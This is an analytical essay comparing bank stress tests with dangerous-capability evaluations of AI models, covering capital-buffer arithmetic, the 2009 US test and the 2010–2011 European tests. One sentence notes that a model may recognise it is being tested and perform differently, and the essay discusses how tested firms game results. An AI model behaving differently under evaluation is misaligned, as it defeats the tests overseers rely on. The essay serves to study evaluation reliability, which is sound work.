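# Bank stress tests as a precedent for relying on imperfect AI capability tests

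## What the two kinds of test measure, and the argument from one to the other

In a supervisory stress test, a bank supervisor estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a hypothetical crisis. American regulators ran the first in early 2009, during a real crisis, and both the United States and the European Union now run them regularly. A dangerous capability evaluation, or capability test, measures whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs.

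Bank stress tests and AI capability tests both have known faults. Bank supervisors still use stress tests, and they defend them largely by saying that the tests made banks hold more capital and manage risk better. That record looks like a precedent for relying on imperfect AI tests. A few writers have compared the two fields, including the law professor Kathryn Judge in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a study for Microsoft. Whether the precedent holds depends on what each test measures and what happens after the results come in.

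### From scenario to capital requirement

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders rather than from depositors and lenders. When loans go bad, the shareholders' money absorbs the loss first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before it fails. Supervisors use the capital ratio, which is capital divided by risk-weighted assets. Risk-weighted assets are a total in which each asset counts in proportion to the risk the rules assign to it. For example, a loan to a company might count in full, and a home mortgage of the same size for half. The version of the ratio that matters most today counts only common equity tier 1 (CET1) as capital, which is mainly ordinary shares and retained profits.

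A US test begins with an adverse scenario. For the 2026 round, the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026) describes a recession in which unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. Federal Reserve staff then apply the central bank's own models to the scenario, using data supplied by the banks (Federal Reserve, 2026). Some models project losses, including how many borrowers stop paying, how much the bank recovers from them and what its trading desks lose when markets fall. Others project income, chiefly the gap between the interest a bank earns and the interest it pays. Staff add the income to the bank's starting capital and subtract the losses, quarter by quarter over nine quarters. This gives a path for the capital ratio, and the test uses the lowest point on that path as its main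 result.

In the Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test, the 32 participating banks had projected losses of nearly $708 billion, and their combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, far above the 4.5% minimum. Projected loan losses were larger than the year before, yet the ratio fell by less than in other recent tests. The Federal Reserve attributes this partly to banks' higher recent interest income, because its models project that strong recent interest income will lead to strong interest income during the crisis. That may be true of a real recession, but different assumptions would have produced a different ratio from the same banks' books. This is an example of model dependence, the degree to which a test result reflects the tester's model or set-up rather than the thing tested.

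In the last step, the test result helps set how much CET1 each large US bank must hold. The requirement has up to three parts, listed in the Federal Reserve's *Annual Large Bank Capital Requirements*: the 4.5% minimum, a stress capital buffer that depends on the bank's own test result and is never below 2.5%, and a surcharge of at least 1% for the banks whose failure would most endanger the global system. After learning its new buffer, a bank has two business days to check its planned dividends and share repurchases against the limits the buffer implies, and it must cut them if they exceed those limits.

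In the European Union, banks run the stress test themselves, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) coordinates the exercise and writes the common rules. The draft for the next round, the EBA's *2027 EU-wide stress test* (2026), requires each bank to project its losses with its own models, "subject to strict constraints", while supervisors review the models and the results. Each bank must also assume that its balance sheet stays the same, so its projections replace maturing loans with similar ones and may not count on raising new capital or selling a division. The test has no pass mark. Supervisors consider the results in their regular review of each bank and use their judgement to decide what to require.

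The constraints are meant to limit banks' ability to choose models that make them look stronger. For some items, the constraints have nearly replaced the models. Up to 2023, banks' own projections of interest income were often close to the limits set by the rules, according to the EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results* (2025), and for 2025 the authority replaced those projections with binding formulas. In that year's test, 64 banks lost a hypothetical €547 billion over three years, and their combined capital ratio fell by 3.7 percentage points, to just above 12%. This larger fall is not evidence that European banks are weaker than American ones, because the scenario, models and time span all differ.

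### The stress capital buffer, worked through

The US buffer follows from a formula in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), which in plain terms reads:

**Stress capital buffer = the greater of 2.5% and (starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)**

The dividends are those the bank plans to pay on its common stock in the fourth to seventh quarters of the test. Share repurchases are not counted. Under the older rules, the Federal Reserve made banks set aside capital in advance for nine quarters of planned dividends and repurchases.

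Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $12 billion of capital, a ratio of 12%. The models project that in the scenario it loses $9 billion and earns $4 billion by its worst quarter. That leaves $7 billion of capital, or a ratio of 7% if risk-weighted assets stay the same. The bank plans to pay $0.5 billion in dividends over the four quarters that count. Its buffer is 12 − 7 + 0.5, or 5.5%, well above the floor. With the 4.5% minimum added, the bank must hold 10%, and it has 12%.

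Now suppose the supervisor's staff revise the loss model and the projected loss rises by a fifth, to $10.8 billion, although nothing about the bank has changed. The ratio now falls to a low of 5.2%, the buffer rises to 7.3% and the total requirement rises to 11.8%.

| Modelled loss ($bn) | Lowest ratio | Buffer | Total requirement | Capital to spare ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 11.0% | 2.5% (floor) | 7.0% | 5.0 |
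| 7.2 | 8.8% | 3.7% | 8.2% | 3.8 |
| 9.0 | 7.0% | 5.5% | 10.0% | 2.0 |
| 10.8 | 5.2% | 7.3% | 11.8% | 0.2 |

A 20% increase in the modelled loss raises the buffer by about a third, because the formula uses the loss that remains after income offsets part of it. If the bank also owed a 1% surcharge as a globally important institution, its requirement would go from 11% to 12.8%. One revised assumption would move it from comfortable compliance to a shortfall. At the other end of the table, this bank's buffer is 2.5% for any modelled loss under $6 billion, however accurate the estimate is.

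Banks sometimes dispute such assumptions. In September 2025 the Federal Reserve decided to recalculate Morgan Stanley's buffer after the bank asked it to reconsider. The Federal Reserve made two changes in its methodology for 2026 that match that decision. It lowered the share of certain loans that it expects a lender to lose when the borrower defaults, and it stopped treating highly rated governments as trading partners that might default. Morgan Stanley's requirement changed because of an argument about a model, though the new assumptions may well be more accurate.

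On 30 September 2026 the board voted 6–1 to dampen such movements by averaging results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). For the bank in the example, 5.5% one year and 7.3% the next would average 6.4%. The averaging starts in 2028, and the Federal Reserve expects it to cut the yearly swings in requirements by about half, according to 鲍's report on a Chinese financial news site, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The original proposal also included a change to the dividend term, so that part of the formula may be different by then. Averaging smooths a model's jumps from year to year but does not correct a model that understates losses every year.

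### A capability test in the same steps

A capability test also starts from an imagined harm. The tester picks a threat, such as a person without scientific training who wants to grow a dangerous virus. Letting a model help with the real task would be irresponsible, so the tester chooses a substitute, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed or a harmless experiment that requires the same skills. The tester then tries to get the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, training or computing time, a process called elicitation. The developer compares the resulting score with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. Safeguards might be filters that block certain answers or tighter security against theft of the model.

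The threat corresponds to the adverse scenario, the tasks and elicitation to the loss and income models, and the score to the projected ratio. The developer usually runs the test itself, sometimes with outside evaluators, so the arrangement is closer to the European stress tests than to the American ones, except that the developer often sets the threshold too.

In an invented example, a developer requires safeguards once a model correctly answers 60 of 100 troubleshooting questions. The same model gets 48 with plain prompts and 63 with a search tool and several tries at each question. Its score depends on the test method, just as the same bank's buffer went from 5.5% to 7.3% under different estimates. But the bank's capital requirement rises and falls with the estimate, so a small error in the estimate causes only a small error in the capital. With a fixed threshold, a small error near 60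 can determine whether the developer has to apply any safeguards.

Errors in eliciting an AI model's abilities also tend toward underestimates, whereas a supervisor's model can overstate a bank's losses about as easily as it can understate them. Weak elicitation can miss an ability the AI model has, but strong elicitation can hardly produce one it lacks, unless the extra training has taught it something new. Tests do sometimes overestimate danger, mostly because the stand-in task may be much easier than the harm it represents.

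Failing to find an ability does not prove its absence. A model that completes a task has shown that it can, but one that fails may have done so partly through bad luck. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of success at each attempt. The probability that a hundred independent attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so a hundred failures do not rule out a 1% success rate. A user who makes a thousand attempts can expect ten successes. More attempts in testing would reduce this problem but not a deeper one, which is that they all use the same set-up. Someone may find a better prompt a month after release, or connect the model to a tool that the tester never tried. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and perform differently.

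Bank results are conditional in a similar way. A bank that finishes the test with a capital ratio of 7% has enough capital for one scenario, as one set of models projects it, but could still fail in a different crisis. The supervisor, however, starts from a balance sheet, an audited list of what the bank owns and owes. A capability tester has no such list of what a model can do, and the test is an attempt to produce one.

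### The argument from precedent

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Supervisory stress tests are imperfect. Their results depend on models, banks have learned to game them, and some banks passed shortly before they failed.
2. Relying on them has been reasonable all the same, because they bring a benefit that survives these flaws.
3. Capability tests are imperfect in comparable ways.
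4. Capability tests bring the same benefit, and it survives their flaws too.
5. Therefore relying on capability tests is reasonable.

The argument seems persuasive mostly because the two kinds of test have similar flaws, but that similarity proves nothing by itself. Horoscopes also depend on a model, the astrologer's, and that doesn't make them reliable. The argument works only if the two kinds of test share a benefit, which has to be named before anyone can check whether AI testing provides it. "Relying" must also mean the same thing throughout. The US stress test sets the size of a buffer above a fixed minimum, and bank examiners and deposit insurance provide further protection. A capability test that alone decides whether a model gets any safeguards is relied on far more heavily, so a record of success in the stress test's more limited role would not show that a test is fit for this one.

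Two different benefits could fill the gap. The evidence defence is that an imperfect test still gives people some information about the risk. The discipline defence is that the test still makes firms safer by changing their conduct, whether or not its results are accurate.

The evidence defence is a claim about probabilities. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test would catch the ability nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance to 2.4%. If the test would catch it only four times out of ten, the chance falls to 13%. In general, with a starting probability *p* and a detection rate *d*, the probability after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]. Even a poor test lowers the probability, so imperfect tests are still informative. But a developer deciding whether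 to release a model needs to know whether the remaining chance is nearer to 2% or 13%, which depends on the detection rate.

For AI, then, the evidence defence needs a credible estimate of how often the tests miss abilities that a model has. Testers could get one by trying their methods on models whose abilities they already know, or by recording what users later manage to do with models that passed. The defence also needs testers to work about as hard at elicitation as the most determined misuser will.

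Banks have limited experience with checks of this kind. A backtest compares a test's predictions with what later happened, so supervisors cannot backtest a crisis projection until a crisis comes. They can, however, check the milder baseline projections. The EBA compared banks' 2023 baseline forecasts of misconduct losses, such as fines and compensation, with the actual losses in 2023 and 2024, and found that banks tend to underestimate losses in the second year. This finding covers only one type of loss in ordinary times.

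The evidence defence also requires a tester who can deal with the finding that a model is dangerous, because a tester who dreads a bad result has reasons to design a test that will not produce one. Judge points out that bank regulators hesitate to run a public exercise that might expose weakness unless they have the means to contain the damage. In 2009 they had public money ready for banks that could not raise enough capital themselves.

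The discipline defence requires much less accuracy from the test. Suppose the bank in the example holds exactly the 10% that the test requires, based on a projected loss of $9 billion, and then loses $10.8 billion in a real crisis. After $4 billion of income, it has $3.2 billion of capital left, before any dividends, which puts it below the regulatory minimum but still solvent. If it had held only 7%, the lowest requirement the formula allows, it would have had $0.2 billion left. The test underestimated the loss but still helped the bank a great deal, because capital absorbs losses from any source, including those missing from the scenario.

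This defence holds for AI only if the safeguards have something of that quality. A filter on questions about viruses gives no protection against a model that is good at breaking into computers. A test that wrongly puts a model below the threshold also triggers no safeguard, whereas a bank whose loss is badly underestimated still holds its 4.5% minimum and its 2.5% floor. The nearest equivalent would be to give every powerful model a set of protections whatever its score, or to routinely add safeguards well before the threshold. The defence also requires the consequence to follow reliably from the result. Banking law usually ensures this, but in February 2026 the Federal Reserve's board froze the existing buffers until 2027, so that year's test changed no bank's requirement. Finally, the defence requires evidence that testing caused the improvement, since a developer might have added the same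 safeguards for other reasons.

The two defences can also conflict. If a result costs a firm money, the firm has a motive to game the test by improving its result without reducing the risk that the test is meant to measure, which makes the result worse evidence. Removing the cost removes that motive, but also much of the discipline. Supervisors have not agreed on how to resolve this. 鲍 reports that Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the think tank Better Markets, considers the test increasingly hollow. He wants the central bank to stop setting capital requirements by it and instead use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions.

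## The 2009 US test that helped restore confidence in banks

At the start of 2009, investors could not tell which of the largest American banks would survive the recession. They did not know how much each bank would lose on its loans, or what the government would do with a bank that ran short of capital. On 10 February the Treasury announced that regulators would test every US banking group with more than $100 billion of assets. The test, called the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, covered 19 groups that held about two-thirds of the assets in the banking system. Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury in 2009 and later became a Federal Reserve governor, calls it "remarkably successful" in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025).

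### The scenario and the shortfalls

In the adverse scenario, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009 and grew only slightly in 2010, house prices fell another 22% in 2009, and unemployment passed 10% in the second half of 2010. Each bank first estimated its own losses and income over the two years, using ranges of loss rates that regulators supplied. More than 150 examiners and analysts then reviewed the estimates, changed assumptions they found too optimistic, and checked the banks' figures against their own models. Bernanke (2009), then the Federal Reserve's chairman, described this review in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* four days after the results came out.

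Regulators published the results on 7 May. According to *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009), the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion in the scenario. Losses on loans alone would come to 9.1% of the total lent, a higher rate than American banks had suffered in the worst years of the 1930s. Income and existing reserves would cover about $363 billion, and capital would have to absorb the rest.

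To pass, a bank had to finish 2010 with Tier 1 capital above 6% of its risk-weighted assets and Tier 1 common capital above 4%. Tier 1 capital includes preferred shares, which usually pay a fixed dividend and take losses only after ordinary shares have. Tier 1 common capital excludes them and resembles today's CET1.

Nine banks had enough capital, and the other ten were $185 billion short in total, based on their position at the end of 2008. Nearly all of the shortfall was in common equity. By May, asset sales, share conversions and better income than projected had covered $110 billion of the shortfall, so regulators told the ten banks to raise the remaining $75 billion by 9 November. Bank of America needed the most, $33.9 billion, and PNC the least, $0.6 billion.

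### How the banks filled the gaps

The day after the results, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley raised $16.6 billion between them in shares and debt, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The audit shows that nine of the ten banks met the deadline without new public money. Most combined several methods, including selling new shares, selling businesses and converting preferred shares into ordinary ones. Citigroup covered its whole $5.5 billion shortfall by converting preferred shares.

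A conversion brings in no cash. It turns holders of preferred shares into ordinary shareholders, who take losses first. This helps explain why, in GAO's figures, the 19 banks' common equity rose by 51% during 2009, from $412.5 billion to $621.9 billion, while their total Tier 1 capital rose by only 1%. Several banks also sold ordinary shares to buy back preferred shares from the Treasury, so private money replaced public money. Common equity is the better protection, since a bank can stop paying dividends on it and investors trusted it more in the crisis. But the total capital protecting the banks' lenders from losses grew by much less than 51%.

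The tenth bank was GMAC, a car lender that needed $11.5 billion and could not raise enough privately. The Federal Reserve reduced GMAC's requirement by $1.8 billion, mainly because the bankruptcies of General Motors and Chrysler had cost GMAC less than projected. The Treasury put in $3.8 billion on 30 December.

### What investors learned

Greg Feldberg covered several of the tested banks as a Federal Reserve analyst in 2009. In testimony to Congress, Feldberg (2024), in *Stress Testing*, suggests that publishing the results may have mattered more than the capital, because it calmed investors' worst fears. Three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York looked for evidence of this in share prices. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, ran an event study, which measures unusual price movements around an announcement.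 Using daily prices from July 2006 to June 2007, they estimated how each bank's shares normally moved with an index of financial companies. They then calculated:

**Abnormal return = actual return − (constant + sensitivity × index return)**

Suppose a bank's shares normally rise by 1.2% when the index rises by 1%, and the constant is zero. If the index rises by 5%, the shares would be expected to rise by 6%. If they rise by 10% instead, the abnormal return is 4%. The economists added up these returns over three days around each of four events. They left out GMAC, which had no publicly traded shares, and compared the nine other banks that fell short with the nine that did not. In the table, the first figure in each cell is a simple average and the second is an average weighted by market value.

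| Event in 2009 | Banks that fell short | Banks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the test, 10 February | −1.2% / 1.2% | −1.3% / −0.4% |
| Terms of public support, 23–25 February | 24.6% / 16.8% | 1.9% / −0.1% |
| Publication of the method, 24 April | −3.9% / 2.4% | 3.2% / 0.5% |
| Results, 7 May | 12.8% / 10.1% | 3.1% / −2.2% |

In late February, before any bank had a result, the government explained how it would treat banks that needed capital. The shares that jumped were those of the banks the test later found short of capital. Investors had evidently already worked out which banks were weak, and those banks' share prices had begun to diverge from the others' in January.

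Investors were less sure how weak these banks were. One explanation for the rise in May, just after regulators had told these banks that they lacked capital, is that the announced gap totaled $75 billion, while analysts had expected $100–200 billion. To test this explanation, Peristiani and colleagues compared each bank's return in May with its announced gap, using its February return as a stand-in for the gap that investors expected. With expectations held constant, banks with larger gaps had lower returns, which suggests that the size of the gap was new information to investors. The result is based on 18 banks and depends on that stand-in, without which the size of the gap had no detectable relation to the May returns.

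The measure of normal behaviour may also have been out of date. The economists chose a period before the crisis so that the panic would not distort their estimates, but a weak bank's shares may have become much more sensitive to the market by 2009. If the shares in the example had come to rise by 2% for each 1% on the index, the 10% rise would be normal. Some of the large abnormal returns could therefore reflect general good news about banks.

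Even a clean result would not show that the test was accurate, because a wrong estimate would also have moved prices if investors believed it. In addition, banks had to raise capital to fill the announced gap. Selling many new shares at a low price hurts existing shareholders, so a larger gap could lower a bank's share price even if investors did not believe the loss estimate. *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements* (Guerrieri and Modugno, 2021) tried to separate these effects in later US tests by comparing how different asset prices reacted. It found that investors responded both to news about future payouts and to signals about banks' resilience. This makes it more plausible that the 2009 results gave investors real information, though the later tests took place in calmer conditions.

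### Projected and actual losses

Later losses are a more direct check on the test's accuracy. GAO halved the two-year loss projections and compared them with the 19 banks' actual losses in 2009.

| Type of loan | Half of projected loss ($bn) | Actual loss in 2009 ($bn) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 51.2 | 19.2 | −62% |
| Second mortgages | 41.6 | 26.1 | −37% |
| Business loans | 30.1 | 21.2 | −29% |
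| Commercial property | 26.5 | 13.5 | −49% |
| Credit cards | 41.2 | 31.6 | −23% |
| Other | 38.9 | 29.5 | −24% |
| All loans | 229.4 | 141.2 | −38% |

The banks also made $56.9 billion on trading, whereas half the projected trading loss was $49.7 billion, although the $56.9 billion includes some income from customers' trades. The OCC (2010), the federal regulator of national banks, made a similar comparison for the eight tested banks it supervised and also found losses far below the projections.

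The models were not necessarily too harsh, because much of the scenario never happened. House prices fell about 2% in 2009, compared with more than 20% in the scenario, but unemployment reached 10%, slightly above the scenario's path. Mortgage losses were furthest below the projections, and credit card losses, which depend heavily on employment, were closest to them. Models that were roughly right would produce that pattern when only part of a scenario came true. This is a loose check, because losses do not arrive evenly over the two years the projections covered, and the share of loans in serious trouble nearly doubled during 2009, so more losses were on the way.

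GMAC did worse, losing more in one year on first mortgages, second mortgages and commercial property than the test had projected for two. GMAC said it had sped up its recognition of losses, which may explain part of the excess. Still, the projections in these categories were too low for the bank that had the most trouble raising capital, even though the total for all 19 banks looked cautious.

### The public money behind the test

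The Treasury had promised to supply capital to any tested bank that could not raise it from investors, using money from the $700 billion that Congress had already approved. According to Judge, this backstop was critical to both the rigour and the credibility of the test. With it, regulators could choose a realistic scenario and publish bad results without leaving the weak banks to fail. Some analysts had expected a whitewash in which even those banks passed.

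Barr remembers 2009 in much the same way. He says the backstop "played a big role" in the test's success and that rigour and transparency became doubly important with public funds at stake. He also lists other support already in place, including federal guarantees on banks' funding and the Federal Reserve's emergency lending. Taxpayers already had a stake in all but one of the 19 banks.

The promise also mattered to investors. A lender who learns that a bank is $5 billion short has reason to pull out before others do, unless someone has committed to cover the shortfall. The Treasury closed its programme for the tested banks in November without investing anything, and GMAC's money came from a separate fund for the car industry. The programme may still have been necessary, because a credible promise can keep private investors calm enough that no bank needs the money, much as deposit insurance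 prevents runs that would otherwise force it to pay out.

The event study supports this reading. The largest price movement came in late February, when the Treasury published the terms on which it would provide capital and Bernanke told Congress that the test would not be a reason to nationalise banks. On a simple average, the banks that later fell short gained nearly twice as much then as they did after the results. The cost of insuring their debt against default also fell, by 0.29 to 0.45 percentage points relative to the other tested banks. The terms on which the Treasury might dilute shareholders mattered little to bondholders, so Peristiani and colleagues conclude that part of the relief was about nationalisation.

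For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a backstop would be safeguards that are ready before the test result arrives, or the ability to delay a release. A developer with neither would find it much harder to publish a finding of danger. European banking supervisors were in a similar position in 2010 and 2011, when they ran stress tests without a common backstop.

### How much the test contributed

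Confidence in the banks returned after the test. American banks and savings institutions sold $0.2 billion of common shares in the first quarter of 2009 and $62.9 billion in the second, mostly after the results came out. Within days of the results, Bernanke noted another good sign, which was that several of the tested banks had announced plans to borrow long-term without a federal guarantee.

But the recovery had started earlier. According to GAO's figures for 12 of the tested banks, insuring $10,000 of debt against default cost about $614 a year at the start of March, $421 at the start of May and $245 at the start of June. The price had therefore fallen by nearly a third before the results came out, and share prices across the economy were rising too. Some of the officials GAO interviewed thought that announcing the test three months before the results had increased uncertainty at first.

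Peristiani and colleagues found that shares in the 50 next-largest banks, which were not tested, barely moved in late February and gained much less than those of the tested banks after the results. However, the 19 tested banks also had the clearest assurance that the government would not let them fail, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the test from the effect of that assurance. In a later account, *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity*, one of the three economists concludes that if the panic was fundamentally about missing information, the test helped to end it by supplying some (Morgan 2011). The share prices cannot show that it was, and the reaction in February suggests that fear of what the government might do was also important.

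The new capital is easier to credit to the test, because regulators told ten named banks how much to raise and by when. But banks also wanted to repay the Treasury, so they would probably have raised some of it anyway. Morgan Stanley had to raise $1.8 billion and raised $7 billion.

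## The European tests of 2010 and 2011

In July 2010, European supervisors published stress test results for individual banks for the first time. Greece had needed emergency loans that May, and investors had begun to doubt whether other euro-area governments could repay their debts. Banks held large amounts of those governments' bonds. Each country was responsible for supporting its own banks, so there was no common fund like the one the US Treasury had ready in 2009.

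The Committee of European Banking Supervisors, the EBA's predecessor, coordinated the 2010 test and published the results in *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010). The test covered 91 banks with 65% of the EU's banking assets. In the adverse scenario, the economy grew by about three percentage points less over two years than in the main forecast, and government bonds lost value. To pass, a bank had to keep its Tier 1 capital above 6% of risk-weighted assets. Seven banks failed, and together they were only €3.5 billion short. The committee said this result partly reflected government support, which made up €169.6 billion of the 91 banks' capital.

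### The Irish banks

Two Irish banks took the test, Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland, and both passed. Bank of Ireland (2010) reported a ratio of 7.1% at the end of the scenario, €933 million above the pass mark. AIB (2010) reported 6.5%, €352 million above it. AIB's projected losses came to about €10.5 billion, so it would have failed if that estimate had been only 3% or 4% higher.

AIB's pass also depended on capital it had not yet raised. It started with €8.5 billion of Tier 1 capital. Even before the shock to government bonds, the scenario included €0.9 billion of income and €9.8 billion of losses for AIB, enough to wipe out that capital. The published figure for its remaining capital was €5.3 billion. Tax relief may explain some of the difference, but new capital probably explains most of it, because banks could count capital-raising plans they had announced before 1 July.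 RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that the pass assumed AIB would complete a €7.4 billion capital plan by the end of the year.

AIB's risk-weighted assets also shrank by 39% in the recession scenario, slightly more than its capital did, so its capital ratio rose from 7.0% to 7.2%. The bond shock then reduced the ratio to 6.5%.

The capital plan soon proved too small. Ireland had set up a state agency to buy the banks' property loans at a discount. In March the regulator had used the discount on the first batch to set AIB's capital requirement. Later discounts were larger, and on 30 September the regulator told AIB to raise another €3 billion, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Press Releases July* (2010). At Anglo Irish Bank, which the European test did not cover, the agency paid on average 58% less than face value for the first two batches and expected to pay 67% less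 for the rest.

On 28 November Ireland agreed an €85 billion rescue. European lenders pledged €45 billion, the IMF €22.5 billion and Ireland €17.5 billion from its own reserves (IMF, 2010). Up to €35 billion was for the banks, including €10 billion to recapitalise them immediately (The Irish Times, *Government statement*). The rest was to finance the state.

Ireland would have needed help with its public finances in any case, so the size of the rescue does not measure the test's error. On the day of the rescue, the regulator also increased the required core tier 1 ratio from 8% to at least 12%, which accounts for part of the new capital the banks had to raise.

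A better check came in March 2011, when the central bank, as a condition of the rescue, ran its own stress test using loan-loss estimates from an outside firm, BlackRock Solutions. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Capital and Liquidity Results Published for Banking Sector* (2011) put the capital needs of four banks at €24 billion, including €13.3 billion for AIB and €5.2 billion for Bank of Ireland. Even without the extra buffers that the central bank added for safety, AIB needed €10.5 billion, eight months after it had passed the European test. The Irish test covered three years instead of two and set a stricter standard, but the size of the gap suggests that the 2010 test had also badly underestimated the losses.

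Patrick Honohan, the central bank's governor, explained the caution in a speech published by the BIS, an international organisation of central banks. He said the banks had to hold more capital than they would otherwise have needed because investors doubted them. When one test loses credibility, the next may therefore have to require more capital.

### Government bonds that could not default

The EBA took over in January 2011 and made the next test stricter. It set the pass mark at 5% but counted only core tier 1 capital, which excluded the preferred shares and other hybrid instruments that had helped banks pass in 2010. The scenario put economic output four percentage points below the forecast.

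The EBA's staff also changed some of the banks' assumptions. Several banks had assumed that when interest rates rose, they could charge borrowers more without paying much more for their own funding. Where this made a bank's interest income rise during the simulated crisis, the EBA held that income at its 2010 level.

On 15 July the European Banking Authority (EBA) published results for 90 banks. Its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) found that 20 banks fell below 5% based on their capital at the end of 2010, with a total shortfall of €26.8 billion. The EBA also counted capital that banks had raised by the end of April 2011, which reduced the number of failures to eight and the total shortfall to €2.5 billion.

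The test treated government bonds differently depending on where a bank recorded them. Bonds that a bank intends to trade go in its trading book at market prices. For these, the EBA assumed a fall in price, which cost the banks €10.5 billion. Bonds that a bank expects to keep usually go in its banking book, where a lower market price need not count as a loss. The EBA applied no price cut to those. Instead, it asked banks to add provisions, money set aside for expected losses:

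**Provision = amount held × probability of default × share lost in a default**

The EBA suggested a default probability of 36.15% for bonds with the lowest credit rating short of default, and a loss of 40% if they defaulted. A bank with €100 of such bonds would set aside €14.46, which the EBA rounded to 15% of the holding. The EBA added this rule in June, after finding that banks were treating their government bonds inconsistently.

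A stress test is supposed to show what happens in the bad case, and an expected loss is a poor guide to that because it averages the bad case with the good one. In this example, the bank loses either €40 or nothing, and the expected loss is €14.46. Provisions on government bonds came to €11.5 billion, about 3% of all provisions in the scenario, even though investors feared a government default more than almost anything else at the time.

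The 2010 test left out sovereign default because supervisors derived bond losses from market yields, a method that the committee acknowledged excluded defaults. The assumed losses on trading-book bonds ranged from 4.2% for Slovenia to 23.1% for Greece. In 2011 the European Banking Authority gave an openly political reason, saying that its approach was in line with the EU's commitment to prevent any member state from defaulting. An official test that included a default would have cast doubt on that commitment. An AI developer that had publicly ruled out some kind of misuse would have a similar reason to leave that misuse out of its tests.

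The EBA also argued that a harsher assumption would mostly affect Greek banks, which held 67% of the €98.2 billion in Greek government debt owned by the tested banks. The other banks held about €32 billion, so a 15% loss would have cost them about €5 billion and a 50% loss about €16 billion, a modest sum when spread across the large banks of several countries. The EBA warned, however, that the indirect effects could be larger, especially if investors became unwilling to lend to banks, as soon happened with Dexia.

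### Dexia

Dexia, a Franco-Belgian group, had been the world's largest lender to local governments. It made long-term loans and paid for them largely with short-term borrowing from other banks and investors. France and Belgium had already rescued it in 2008. The National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* (2011) reported that Dexia's core tier 1 ratio fell from 12.1% to 10.4% in the July 2011 test, still more than twice the pass mark.

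*A closer look at Dexia* (De Groen, 2011) reports that Dexia was still pointing to its strong capital ratios a month before its second rescue. On 3 October the rating agency Moody's put Dexia's three main banks under review for a downgrade, and depositors in Belgium and Luxembourg withdrew large sums. On 10 October, less than three months after the stress test results, the Belgian government nationalised Dexia's Belgian bank for €4 billion. That December the European Commission approved temporary guarantees from Belgium, France and Luxembourg on up to €45 billion of borrowing by the rest of the group.

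Two problems contributed to Dexia's collapse, the first of which was the fall in the value of its bonds. Yale New Bagehot's *Belgium, France, Luxembourg*, a case study of Dexia's rescues, puts the bank's government bonds at €22 billion at the end of 2010, with write-downs of more than 21% on some of them. Dexia lost €11.6 billion in 2011, and FIRSTonline, an Italian news site, attributes €4.6 billion of this to the Greek debt crisis and most of the rest to the break-up of the group.

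The other problem was funding. In September 2011 Dexia needed €96 billion of short-term money and also faced demands for €44 billion of collateral on interest rate swaps, contracts it used to protect itself against changes in interest rates. When rates fell, the swaps lost value and Dexia had to hand over collateral. Its fixed-rate loans gained value at the same time, so it was not necessarily poorer, but it could not use that gain to meet the demands. The collateral alone came to twice the value of its government bonds.

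A capital test would miss most of this because it measures whether a bank's assets would still exceed its debts after a crisis, whereas Dexia needed cash immediately. The 2011 test included higher funding costs, but because it held balance sheets fixed, it assumed that banks could keep borrowing if they paid more. This was a major assumption, since more than half of the tested banks' borrowing from markets and other banks was due for repayment within two years.

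The two problems were connected, however. Lenders had become reluctant to fund Dexia because it held €21 billion of Greek, Italian and other vulnerable government bonds, according to a Financial Times account quoted in Better Markets' *Dexia brought to a halt* (2011). A harsher bond scenario might have led Dexia to raise capital, which might have kept some lenders. But that scenario would not have shown how long the bank could survive if lenders left anyway.

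Michel Barnier, the EU commissioner responsible for financial markets, said the problem was more one of liquidity, or access to cash, than of solvency. That was a fair description of how the crisis began, but a shortage of cash can make a bank insolvent by forcing it to sell its businesses at a loss. The losses eventually exhausted the parent company's capital, and Belgium and France put in another €5.5 billion in 2012.

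### The defence of the 2011 test

Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reports the European Commission's argument that Dexia's pass did not discredit the test, because the market for government bonds had worsened since July. That would be a good defence of a forecast, but a stress test is meant to show whether a bank could survive conditions worse than current ones. The EBA's own report had warned in July that a deeper government debt crisis could make funding scarcer and more expensive.

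That report also said that bringing every bank above 5% was "necessary but not sufficient", and the EBA asked national supervisors to act on banks that had passed narrowly and held large amounts of vulnerable government bonds. Sixteen banks had finished between 5% and 6%. The request was a sensible precaution against small errors in the estimates, but it did not cover Dexia, which De Groen notes ranked 12th of the 90 banks. A wider margin around a pass mark does not help when the test leaves out the main risk. Extra safeguards for AI models that score close to a capability threshold would have the same limitation.

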